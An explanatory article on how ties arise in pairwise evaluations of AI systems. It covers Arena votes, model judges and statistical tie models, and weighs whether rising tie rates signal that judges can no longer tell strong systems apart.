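# Rising tie rates among AI judges as a warning sign of evaluation saturation

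## What a tie is and what it might mean

A common way to evaluate AI systems is to give two of them the same question, show both answers to a judge and ask which is better. The judge may be a member of the public, an expert or another AI model, and is often allowed to declare a tie. For example, if the request is "Name a color of the rainbow" and one model answers "red" while the other answers "green", the judge can declare a tie. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to test automatic graders. It has seven correct answers, so a grader that strongly prefers some of them to others is making a mistake.

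The tie over the rainbow is the right verdict. But a judge might also call a tie between two models' summaries of a long contract when one leaves out the termination clause, either because the judge missed the omission or because it thought the clause unimportant. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these cases apart, so a change in the tie rate, the share of all comparisons that end in a tie, is hard to interpret. A rise could mean that AI systems have become equally good or that judges can no longer tell strong systems apart.

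### How judges compare answers

Chatbot Arena, a public voting site now called Arena, asks visitors to compare two answers instead of scoring each one. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that thousands of strangers won't agree on a grading standard, so one reader's 7 out of 10 can be another's 9. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can keep chatting with both until one seems better. In the 2023 and 2024 votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes, the visitor had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad.

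The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count toward the rankings. Arena uses the valid votes to compute a score for each model, on a scale like that of chess ratings. Rating systems of this kind usually treat a tie like a draw in chess, moving the two ratings toward each other as though the models had shown equal strength. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that interpretation and suspect that a draw is better evidence about the question than about the models.

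Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many evaluations use a language model as the judge, here called a model judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. A model judge can compare two answers and pick one or declare a tie. It can also score a single answer, and it can be given a reference solution for either task. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring needs only one judgment per answer but may miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

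A reward model is similar to an AI judge. It learns from pairs of answers with a known winner to score the quality of any answer, and developers train other models to score highly. Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models trained on its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). A user's vote can therefore affect the scores of answers that the user never saw.

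### Five things that go by the name of tie

The simplest kind of tie is the tie vote, in which a judge compares two answers and finds neither better. A tie vote can reflect different attitudes. Arena's builders meant the tie button for voters who are unsure, which is slightly different from being sure that the answers are equal. Judges also differ in their tie threshold, the smallest perceived difference at which they will name a winner. One judge may pick a winner because of a single clumsy sentence, while another would call the same pair a tie.

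A both-bad vote expresses something else. Chen and colleagues model it with an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the voter will accept it. If the voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and the threshold is $r$, the verdict is "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

Two answers can tie without being equally good. One could be poor and the other dreadful. The threshold for a tie can also change even if the models don't.

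Some datasets nonetheless count both-bad votes as ties. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues describe, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were both-bad, so counting the both-bad votes as ties raises the tie rate from about 19% to about 36%. The choice can also change the trend, because for the same pairs of unchanged models, both-bad votes rose over time while tie votes stayed flat.

A judge that scores answers one at a time never declares a tie, but it may give two answers the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model judges on a sample of 5,000 prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. In the other cases, the judge scored the two answers equally or scored the rejected one higher. Scores bunched near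 the top of the scale and changed between repeated runs, so many of these comparisons were near-ties, and rerunning the judge might change the verdict.

Averages can bunch even more tightly. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had a model judge score eight AI models' summaries of 445 contracts. On hallucination, meaning unsupported content, every model's average rounded to a perfect 1.00, and only 0.00225 separated the best from the worst. The researchers also measured the fraction of details about people, companies and other entities that each model's summaries preserved, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. A summary can omit a great deal without inventing anything, so the second measure does not prove the first wrong. Still, a buyer who looked only at the hallucination scores would have seen an eight-way tie between models whose summaries differed a good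 deal.

Correcting for position bias, a model judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, also produces ties. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's answer when it came first, but preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model, when the researchers swapped the order. To correct for this, they run the judge once in each order and record a win only if the same answer wins both times. They count inconsistent results as ties.

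The number of ties the swapping rule produces depends on the judge and the material. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of answers that even people could not always tell apart. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The rule counts the inconsistent pairs as ties, even where the judge named a winner both times. Newer judges are also inconsistent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which uses a different test set, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, compared with 32.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

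The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) interprets such a flip as a sign that the judge cannot confidently distinguish the answers. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) similarly attributes flips by judges of search results to their missing the gap in quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) makes finer distinctions. A judge that answers "Equal" in both orders is abstaining stably, one that answers "Equal" in only one order is disagreeing with itself, and one that names opposite winners has reversed. In one condition that allowed an "Equal" verdict, between 8.6% and 27.1% of pairs received that verdict in only one order. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that answered "Equal" to everything would be perfectly consistent but would never pick a winner.

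A statistical tie concerns overall scores and may involve no tie votes. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error around all the scores, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. If one model scores 1500 and another 1493, each give or take 5 points, either could be stronger, so they are tied. A seven-point lead means the higher-rated model should win only about 51% of the time, so scores can be this close even if every voter picked a winner.

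Two models' scores can also be statistically distinguishable when most voters declare a tie. If 80% of voters declare a tie and the rest favor one model by three to one, enough votes will show a statistically significant difference. Collecting more votes can therefore resolve a statistical tie, but it only makes the estimate of the tie rate more precise and gives no reason to expect a lower rate.

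### Why an evaluation stops separating systems

An evaluation is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems, whatever the cause. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more narrowly for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The top models must be statistically alike and also close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they are alike but well below that score, the paper calls it stagnation, which may come from noise, an insensitive test or a weakness the models share. The paper also notes that saturation can be good news, since the task may be solved if the test was valid.

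One possible cause of ties is parity, meaning that the systems are equally good at the tasks that matter. Showing this takes more evidence than a run of equally good answers to whatever questions happened to be asked.

Those questions may have been too easy. At a task ceiling, every strong system answers equally well, so the evaluation can't show how the systems would do on harder work. The rainbow question is an extreme case. Tang and colleagues found draws 1.37 times as likely on the queries that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, which fits this explanation, although the difficulty ratings came from a model.

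Or the answers may differ in quality while the judge cannot see the difference, which is a judge limit. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3. They also found that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was shown misled it. So a judge limit found in one setup may not hold in another, such as one that includes a reference solution.

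Harder questions are the obvious fix for a task ceiling, but they may make a judge limit worse because the judge then has harder answers to grade. A judge limit also does not always produce ties. A judge that cannot tell which answer is better may pick the longer one, or the one on the left, and its vote will be recorded as a clear preference.

Tie rates can also change because someone has altered the voting options or the counting rules, even if the systems and judges stay the same. Arena added its "both are bad" button on April 29, 2023, a few days after the start of the public voting log that Chen and colleagues use, which gave voters an alternative to calling two equally useless answers a tie. Voting options also differ between arenas. In one that NVIDIA describes, annotators can prefer an answer or strongly prefer it, declare a tie, mark both outputs as bad, or skip the pair. With fewer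 choices, annotators might record a mild preference as a tie.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more changes of this sort. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary one-model chats. It drops skipped comparisons, so every vote from this source is decisive. If 20 of 100 existing votes were ties, adding 25 such votes would lower the tie rate from 20% to 16% even if nobody's judgment changed. In July 2025, Arena changed how it weights votes, which widened the margins of error and produced more tied ranks. That change affected statistical ties but not individual verdicts.

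### The argument for a warning sign

Rising tie rates may be a warning about AI oversight, the work of checking, grading and correcting what AI systems produce.

1. Tie rates are rising among the people and models that judge AI answers.
2. Parity, easy questions and changes in the rules do not explain the rise.
3. So judges are reaching their limit: strong answers still differ in quality, and the judges increasingly fail to see how.
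4. So oversight that relies on those judges is weakening.

Premise 1 is a historical claim, so testing it requires a long series of verdicts in which the meaning of "tie" and the counting rule stay the same. Neither a rise in both-bad votes nor a leaderboard with more tied ranks would be an adequate test.

The step from premise 2 to line 3 is an argument by elimination, so it depends on a complete list of rival explanations. One missing explanation is a shift in the tie threshold. Voters might see differences as well as ever but be less inclined to pick a winner when the difference is small, perhaps because both answers are already good enough.

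Line 4 needs a further assumption, that trouble in ranking good answers carries over to the judgments on which oversight depends. The link is direct for some uses, such as training a reward model, which learns from verdicts about which answer is better. If judges cannot supply those verdicts for the strongest answers, training has no signal to follow there. Other uses are less closely tied to ranking. Choosing between two excellent summaries is a different task from noticing a dangerous error in a summary, and a judge might lose the first ability while keeping the second.

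## What statistical models say about tie rates

Statisticians developed ways to handle ties decades before anyone compared chatbots. Agresti notes in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992) that three classic papers use the same data set, from an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. The formulas in these papers relate the tie rate to both the gap between competitors and the way the judge decides. Anyone treating rising tie rates as a warning sign of saturation needs to separate these two influences.

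### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

The standard model for comparisons without ties is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a positive number $\pi_i$, its merit, and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

An AI system with three times its rival's merit should win three votes in four. If we write merit as $\pi_i = e^{x_i}$, where $x_i$ is the system's score, the probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

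A model in which the chances of winning and losing add up to 1 can't account for ties. Chatbot Arena's builders therefore counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which shrinks the gap between scores as ties increase. Suppose system A gets 50 votes, system B gets 10, and 40 voters declare a tie. Counting ties as halves gives A 70% of the points and a lead of 147 points on the chess-like scale. Dropping the ties leaves A with five wins for every loss and a lead of 280 points. If ties rise to 70 in 100 and the remaining votes still favor A by five to one, A's lead under the half-and-half rule falls to 70 points, although the people who picked a winner agree as strongly as before. So if scores draw together under this rule as ties rise, that is not independent evidence of parity.

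Rao and Kupper (1967) instead gave the judge a tie threshold, $\eta$, measured on the same scale as the scores. With $\nu = e^{\eta}$, which is at least 1,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i + \nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

A competitor's probability of winning a vote is the Bradley–Terry probability that it would beat a rival with $\nu$ times its actual rival's merit. When $\nu = 1$, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equal competitors tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$, so they tie a third of the time when $\nu = 2$.

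Davidson (1970) treated the tie as a third outcome with a weight of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two merits:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \lambda\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \lambda\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how readily judges declare ties. At $\lambda = 0$ they never do, and at $\lambda = 1$ they declare a tie in a third of comparisons between equally strong competitors.

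Both models make ties most common between systems of equal merit, but they differ in how they split the decisive votes. If one system has four times its rival's merit, and both models are set so that equals tie a third of the time, Rao and Kupper's formula gives 22% ties and six wins for every loss, while Davidson's gives 29% ties and four wins for every loss. Davidson's win-loss ratio equals the ratio of the merits whatever the value of $\lambda$, in keeping with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's principle that the odds between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. In Rao and Kupper's model, a higher threshold turns more close calls into ties, which leaves the remaining votes more lopsided. So if voters became more reluctant to pick a winner, Davidson's model would predict no change in how the remaining votes split, while Rao and Kupper's would predict a wider margin.

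Both also come from a literature that developed in settings where ties were a minority outcome and meant that the players were nearly equal, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out. Neither condition can be assumed in a dataset that counts both-bad votes as ties.

### Fitting the models to Arena votes

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested these models on 1,374,996 Arena comparisons between 129 AI models. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons. The original versions, with one tie parameter for the whole site, missed the observed tie frequencies by more than 10%. This may be partly because both formulas assume that ties become more common as scores get closer, while Tang and colleagues found little sign of that pattern in Arena data.

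Ameli and colleagues therefore let the tie parameter vary from pair to pair. The 3,455 pairs were too many for each to have its own free parameter, so they gave each AI model a short list of tie coefficients and calculated each pair's parameter by adding a contribution from each of its two models. On the data used for fitting, the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair fell from 103.5 with the original Rao–Kupper model to 16.8 with 20 coefficients per AI model.

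Much of that gain disappeared on the tenth of the data that was held back, where the error was 67.4 with a single tie parameter, 32.1 with ten coefficients per AI model and 66.4 with 20. The largest version, which had 2,709 parameters, had partly fitted the noise. The version with ten coefficients per model still halved the error, which is decent evidence that some pairs of AI models tie more often than their scores suggest. The fit does not explain why, but it means Arena's tie rate depends on which models are paired, so a new mix of pairings could raise it even without any change in voters or improvement in models.

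None of this had much effect on the leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 versions of the models, with and without ties, and even the two most different rankings put about 98% of pairs in the same order. In *POLYRATING*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) likewise found that Davidson's model and the half-and-half rule predicted Arena votes almost equally well, while Rao and Kupper's model did somewhat worse. Readers can mostly ignore how ties are handled if they only want to know which system ranks higher, but not if they want to know why the tie rate moved.

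### The threshold model

For that purpose, the most useful model is one that describes the judge. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959) starts from the observation that judges often have no real preference, while some methods of the time forced them to choose and others threw the ties away or divided them between the competitors. It assumes that the judge perceives the difference between two things with some random error. The perceived difference follows a normal distribution whose mean is the true gap $d$. Call its standard deviation $\sigma$ the noise. If the perceived difference lies between $-t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the tie threshold, the judge declares a tie. Otherwise the judge names the winner that the perceived difference favors. This gives

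$$P(\text{tie}) = \Phi\left(\frac{t-d}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-t-d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The better system loses with probability $\Phi((-t-d)/\sigma)$ and wins the rest of the time. Agresti shows that replacing the normal curve with the similar logistic one yields Rao and Kupper's formula, so the two models rest on the same idea.

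Suppose two systems are equally good, so the gap is 0, and that the threshold is 0.5 and the noise 1. The tie rate is $\Phi(0.5) - \Phi(-0.5) = 0.691 - 0.309$, or about 38%, and the decisive votes split evenly. Now suppose one system is better by a full unit and the judge calls ties more readily, with a threshold of 0.8. The tie rate is $\Phi(-0.2) - \Phi(-1.8) = 0.421 - 0.036$, again about 38%, but the better system takes 94% of the decisive votes.

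| True gap | Tie threshold | Noise | Tie rate | Split of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 50 to 50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 38% | 94 to 6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 28% | 75 to 25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 6% | 54 to 46 |

A tie rate of 38% can therefore occur whether quality is equal or very different, and only the split among the non-tied judgments distinguishes the two cases. The typewriter ribbons are a small real example. Six of the 30 secretaries had no preference between ribbons 1 and 3, and six had none between ribbons 2 and 5. Among those with a preference, ribbon 3 beat ribbon 1 by 21 to 3, but ribbon 5 beat ribbon 2 by only 16 to 8. With so few judges, some of that difference may be due to chance.

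The tie rate and the split are together enough to estimate the gap and the threshold. Researchers who run taste tests do this routinely, and *Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol* (2012) describes how to calculate standard errors for both estimates. But the formula contains only the ratios $d/\sigma$ and $t/\sigma$, so the votes can only be used to estimate the gap and the threshold in units of the judge's noise. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving both the gap and the threshold. With votes on only one pair of systems, we can't tell whether the judge has become noisier or the systems have moved closer together while the judge has become more willing to pick a winner.

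### Why a struggling judge may tie less

In the threshold model, judges who reach their limit may declare fewer ties, contrary to the assumption behind using rising tie rates as a warning sign. In the example with a gap of 1, doubling the noise lowers the tie rate from 38% to 28%, because random error pushes more of the perceived differences past the threshold in one direction or the other. With ten times the original noise, only 6% of the verdicts are ties, but the better system wins just 54% of the decisive votes. This judge is close to guessing, though someone who looked only at the tie rate might think it unusually discerning.

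More noise can also raise the tie rate. If the true gap is 2 and the threshold is 0.8, doubling the noise raises the tie rate from 11% to 19%, because errors make the observed gap fall below the threshold more often. As noise increases, the tie rate always falls if the true gap is below the threshold, but first rises and then falls if the gap is above it.

A judge can also consistently miss what makes one answer better, like the judge who overlooked the missing termination clause. This breaks the model's assumption that the perceived difference centers on the true gap. In the example with a threshold of 0.8 and noise of 1, if the judge misses the one-unit gap entirely, the tie rate rises from 38% to 58% and the decisive votes split evenly. The argument concerns this kind of judge limit, which does raise the tie rate, but two equally good systems would produce the same votes.

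In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, food scientists Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. In the main experiments with potato chips, only about 30% of the tasters chose the single "no preference" option, and the rest said they liked one sample better. When the response sheet offered two or three ways of expressing no preference, up to about 60% chose one of them. In the threshold model with a gap of 0, this change to the response sheet raised the threshold from about 0.39 to about 0.84, in units of noise. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than American ones.

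Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that a majority reported false preferences between identical samples, this time with orange juice and cookies as well as chips. They attribute this to a hidden demand in the test, because people who are asked for a preference tend to give one. Some false preferences are therefore not perceptual errors. The threshold model has no term for wanting to be helpful, so some of this eagerness will appear as a lower estimated threshold.

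One remedy is to measure a baseline. Taste researchers measure the share of people who report a preference between identical samples, which they call the identicality norm, and compare results for real products with it. An evaluator of AI systems could similarly show judges pairs of answers from the same model. However, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that an earlier test of this kind raised too many false alarms unless the norm came from a very large sample. The norm can also differ between product categories, so a baseline from casual chat might not suit legal analysis.

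A model judge's threshold also depends on the response format. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct scores. On 7,000 pairs of answers, it gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time, but it tied only 3.9% of the same pairs when asked to compare them directly. Unlike the potato chip tasters, this judge had good grounds for many of its extra preferences. Its effective rate of correct choices rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, because it could detect differences that were lost in its coarse scores. A fall in ties can therefore come from guessing or from a format that makes better use of what the judge can detect, and pairs with a known answer are needed to tell which.

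### How many votes it takes to separate two systems

Enough votes can resolve a statistical tie even when the judge is nearly guessing. On the chess-like scale, a system that leads its rival by $\Delta$ points should win a share

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of the decisive votes, if the scores describe decisive votes only. A lead of 25 points gives 53.6%, which no single voter would notice. To detect it, an evaluator can test whether the share differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of decisive votes that gives the test an 80% chance of success is roughly

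$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For $p = 0.536$, the evaluator needs about 1,500 decisive votes, or about 2,500 votes in total if 40% are ties. The required number grows with the inverse square of the lead, so it rises steeply as systems get closer. Separating systems 7 points apart takes about 19,000 decisive votes.

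By the same formula, the judge with ten times the noise, which preferred the better system in 54% of decisive votes, would need about 1,100 such votes to separate the two systems. An evaluation can therefore keep ranking systems correctly after its individual verdicts have become only slightly better than chance, so weak verdicts alone do not show that it is saturated. One such verdict is still little help in checking a single answer.

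The calculation treats every vote as independent. Agresti questions this assumption even for the typewriter ribbons, because the same 30 secretaries rated every pair, and one person's ratings may be correlated. Treating the ratings as independent still gives sound estimates of the merits with enough data, but the margins of error are wrong. The same problem would arise on a voting site if a few people cast a large share of the votes.

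### What more votes cannot repair

Extra votes average out errors that differ from judge to judge, but not an error that all the judges share. Suppose system A is 25 points better than system B, but B writes longer answers and every judge gives length a bonus worth 40 points. The votes will settle on a 15-point lead for B. After about 4,200 decisive votes, the evaluator has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant lead for B, and further votes make that false lead look more certain.

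Bonuses of this size are realistic. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that length shifted ratings by about 41 points on average with human judges on Arena and by about 48 with model judges on another dataset. On the scale they used, 50 points separated Arena's best model from its tenth best. Some of the length effect may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more useful. Position shifted ratings by about 38 points with model judges and by less than 3 with humans. Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position but not for length, because a model that tends to write long answers does so in either position.

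Judges also differ in how well they discriminate, and a ranking that ignores this can go wrong in a similar way. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (x_i - x_j)}}.$$

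A judge with a large $\gamma_k$ reacts to small differences, and one with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random. Xu and colleagues compared this judge-aware model with the ordinary one, which treats all judges alike, in simulations with judges of mixed ability. The ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score less than 95% of the time. Their coverage fell further as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that stayed biased. The judge-aware model's coverage stayed close to 95%.

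Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, does something similar for judges who give scores. The method estimates each judge's discrimination separately from the thresholds at which that judge moves from one score to the next, so a lenient judge does not automatically look unreliable. On three benchmarks, the combined scores matched human ratings better than a plain average did.

Neither method needs human labels. Each infers which judges to trust from patterns in their verdicts, which limits what it can detect. Ahn's model assumes that judges' ratings of an answer are independent given its true quality, an assumption that fails if all the judges are biased toward long answers. Xu and colleagues caution that $\gamma_k$ measures discrimination relative to the model's learned ranking, not whether the judge is right.

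In their formula, judge $k$'s discrimination, $\gamma_k$, multiplies the score difference, so halving every judge's discrimination has the same effect on the votes, including ties, as halving every gap between the systems. Comparing judges can show that one discriminates less well than the rest. But if all of them lose discrimination at the same rate, the votes will look as though the systems had converged, and an evaluator would need pairs whose true gap is known from another source to tell the two apart.

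## Ties and narrowing scores on the Arena leaderboard

The warning-sign argument starts from the claim that judges declare ties more often than they used to. Arena is a good place to check this because the public has voted there since 2023, but no published series of Arena tie rates runs from 2023 to 2026 under a single counting rule. The available figures come from different periods and sites and use different definitions of a tie, and together they do not establish a rise.

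Scores at the top of the leaderboard are also close together, but this has little bearing on how often individual voters declare a tie.

### Tie rates from 2023 to 2026

The longest record is the voting log that Chen and colleagues analyzed, which ends in August 2024. They focused on 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed, and reported the tie rate for the whole period and for 2024 alone. Subtracting the 2024 votes from the total shows that ties made up about 16% of votes from May to December 2023, give or take a percentage point for rounding, compared with 19.3% of the 2024 votes.

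That is a small rise, but voters do not seem to have become more willing to declare ties. When Chen and colleagues followed the same pairs of models over time, the tie rate changed by −0.09 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about ±0.4 points. Most of the difference between the two years therefore probably comes from changes in which models were compared, since Arena kept adding new ones and retiring old ones. The new models were generally stronger, and if that caused the rise, it would support the argument. The rise could also reflect closer matches, or more pairings between related models.

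By early 2025 the tie rate on Chatbot Arena was back at 16%, and another 16% of votes were both-bad. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, compares these figures with those from a newer site of the same name, where people judge small web applications instead of chat answers. There, 7.8% of votes were ties and 18% were both-bad. Vichare and colleagues think web applications are easier to tell apart, and they trace many of the both-bad votes to code that would not compile or that relied on missing libraries.

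Plain ties were half as common on one site as on the other at about the same time. That gap is larger than any change in Chatbot Arena's tie rate between 2023 and early 2025. A shift in what people ask for could easily affect the tie rate more than a change in the models or the voters.

*A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a post by LMArena (as the site was then called), accompanies a release of about 140,000 conversations from mid-2025. The data list ties and both-bad votes separately, but the post doesn't give the overall share of either. Calculating a share requires choosing how to count these votes, and researchers choose differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a research version of the data, scores a tie as half a win and a both-bad vote as a loss. Chen and colleagues counted both as half a win when calculating their ratings.

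Arena also publishes its leaderboard without ties, which provides the newest figure. In a recent snapshot, the second-place model had 20,779 votes with ties and 15,792 without, a drop of 24%. The drop was between 23% and 26% across the leading models. This is a marked increase from 16% in early 2025 if Arena removes only plain ties, but if it also removes both-bad votes, the comparable earlier figure is 32% and the rate has fallen.

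| Votes | Period | Ties | Both-bad | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of unchanged models (Chen and colleagues) | May–Dec 2023 | about 16% | about 16% | about 32% |
| Pairs of unchanged models (Chen and colleagues) | Jan–Aug 2024 | 19.3% | 17.2% | 36.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (Vichare and colleagues) | early 2025 | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| WebDev Arena (Vichare and colleagues) | from Dec 2024 to early 2025 | 7.8% | 18% | 26% |
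| Leading models on the text leaderboard (Arena) | recent | unclear | unclear | 23–26% left out as ties |

A researcher could build a better series of tie rates from the raw votes, at least up to mid-2025. LMSYS (2023), the research group that ran the site in its early years, released 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023, and larger releases followed. More recently, Arena published the full history of its leaderboards. Those scores can show when the leading models moved closer together, but tie rates have to be calculated from individual votes.

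### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

In 2024, an analyst who counted both-bad votes as ties would have seen unchanged models tie more often and might have wrongly concluded that voters could no longer tell them apart. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pairs of unchanged models, the both-bad share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, almost entirely at the expense of decisive votes. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

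The decisive votes suggest that voters were not losing the ability to tell answers apart. If they were, the stronger model in each pair would win a shrinking share of these votes, drifting toward 50%. In 2024 it won 66.5% of them, with no trend. The margin of error allows for a change of at most about two points over the seven months, while both-bad votes rose by about 14 points. The 2023 data support this conclusion less well, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, though few people were voting then, on a small set of models.

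Either voters' standard for an acceptable answer rose, or voters looked for flaws more carefully. Chen and colleagues cannot tell which, but they found the change both within individual voters, whom they tracked by network address, and among newcomers casting their first recorded vote. Across the whole site, people's expectations roughly kept pace with the models. Both-bad votes went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later month would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the earlier month.

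These results show that voters did not get worse at judging the same models. The argument, however, is about how well voters judge much stronger models, which these results can't show because the design depends on models staying the same.

### How Arena's rules and users move the rate

The voting change of May 2026 makes recent tie rates especially hard to compare with older ones. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It began counting these votes on May 12 and gradually added the ones it had collected since March. Because Arena discards skipped comparisons, none of these votes are ties.

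The effect could be large. If 36% of votes in ordinary battles are ties or both-bad, and a third of all counted votes come from the inserted battles, the combined rate would fall to 24%, about what the recent leaderboard shows. The ordinary battles need not have changed. But if the 24% consists of plain ties alone, the same arithmetic implies that plain ties have reached 36% of ordinary votes, more than double the rate in early 2025. Arena says only that the new source "meaningfully increases" the number of votes, so the published figures fit either explanation.

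Some users who skip would presumably have declared a tie if they could. Others who see no difference may pick a winner anyway. Arena found that voters in the inserted battles favored the answer on the left, whereas Dekoninck and colleagues found almost no such bias among Arena voters in earlier years. Some of these voters therefore seem to be picking a winner without a real preference, much like the potato chip tasters. Arena corrects the models' scores for the bias, but the votes still count as wins rather than ties.

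Filtering has smaller effects. In July 2025, Arena began filtering out very common prompts more strictly, which removes about 10% of votes. In the older log that Chen and colleagues used, both-bad votes made up only 11.1% of votes on prompts flagged as very common, and removing duplicates raised the overall both-bad share from 17.1% to 17.7%. In September 2025, Arena also began removing requests for images that users had sent to text-only models. Both models fail such requests, so these battles had probably drawn many both-bad votes. Another filter from that month drops voters whose choices look arbitrary. Arena has applied its filters more consistently since January 2026, which improves the rankings but makes tie rates from before and after that change harder to compare.

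The questions have changed too. LMArena reported a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding by mid-2025. Part of that increase may come from a new labeling model, which found 60% of the hard prompts in LMArena's test, compared with 49% for the old one. The inserted battles of 2026 also have longer and harder questions and more coding. If easy questions produce more ties, this shift should have lowered the tie rate, and it could hide a rise in ties on questions of any given difficulty.

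Votes no longer always come from separate conversations. Since a redesign in May 2025, people have been able to vote, see the models' names and then continue the conversation with two new models. By July, about 30% of votes were follow-ups, and one conversation contained 118 votes. After a decisive vote, both new models continue from the winning answer. After a tie or a both-bad vote, each continues from the answer on its own side, so the two models in the next comparison are no longer responding to the same conversation.

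### Close scores and tied ranks

Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, reported that four companies were within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. Scores at the top were still close in a recent snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard. The top model, from Google, scored 1526, Meta's best scored 1511 and Anthropic's best scored 1507. The tenth-place model scored 1497. With a 29-point lead over that model, the top model would be expected to earn about 54% of the points in head-to-head comparisons, counting each tie as half a point.

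The top models have moved far ahead of older ones while staying close to one another. According to Arena, the average score of the top five rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Close scores at the top therefore don't show that progress has stopped. They are consistent with either several companies improving at a similar pace or voters no longer noticing the differences among their best models.

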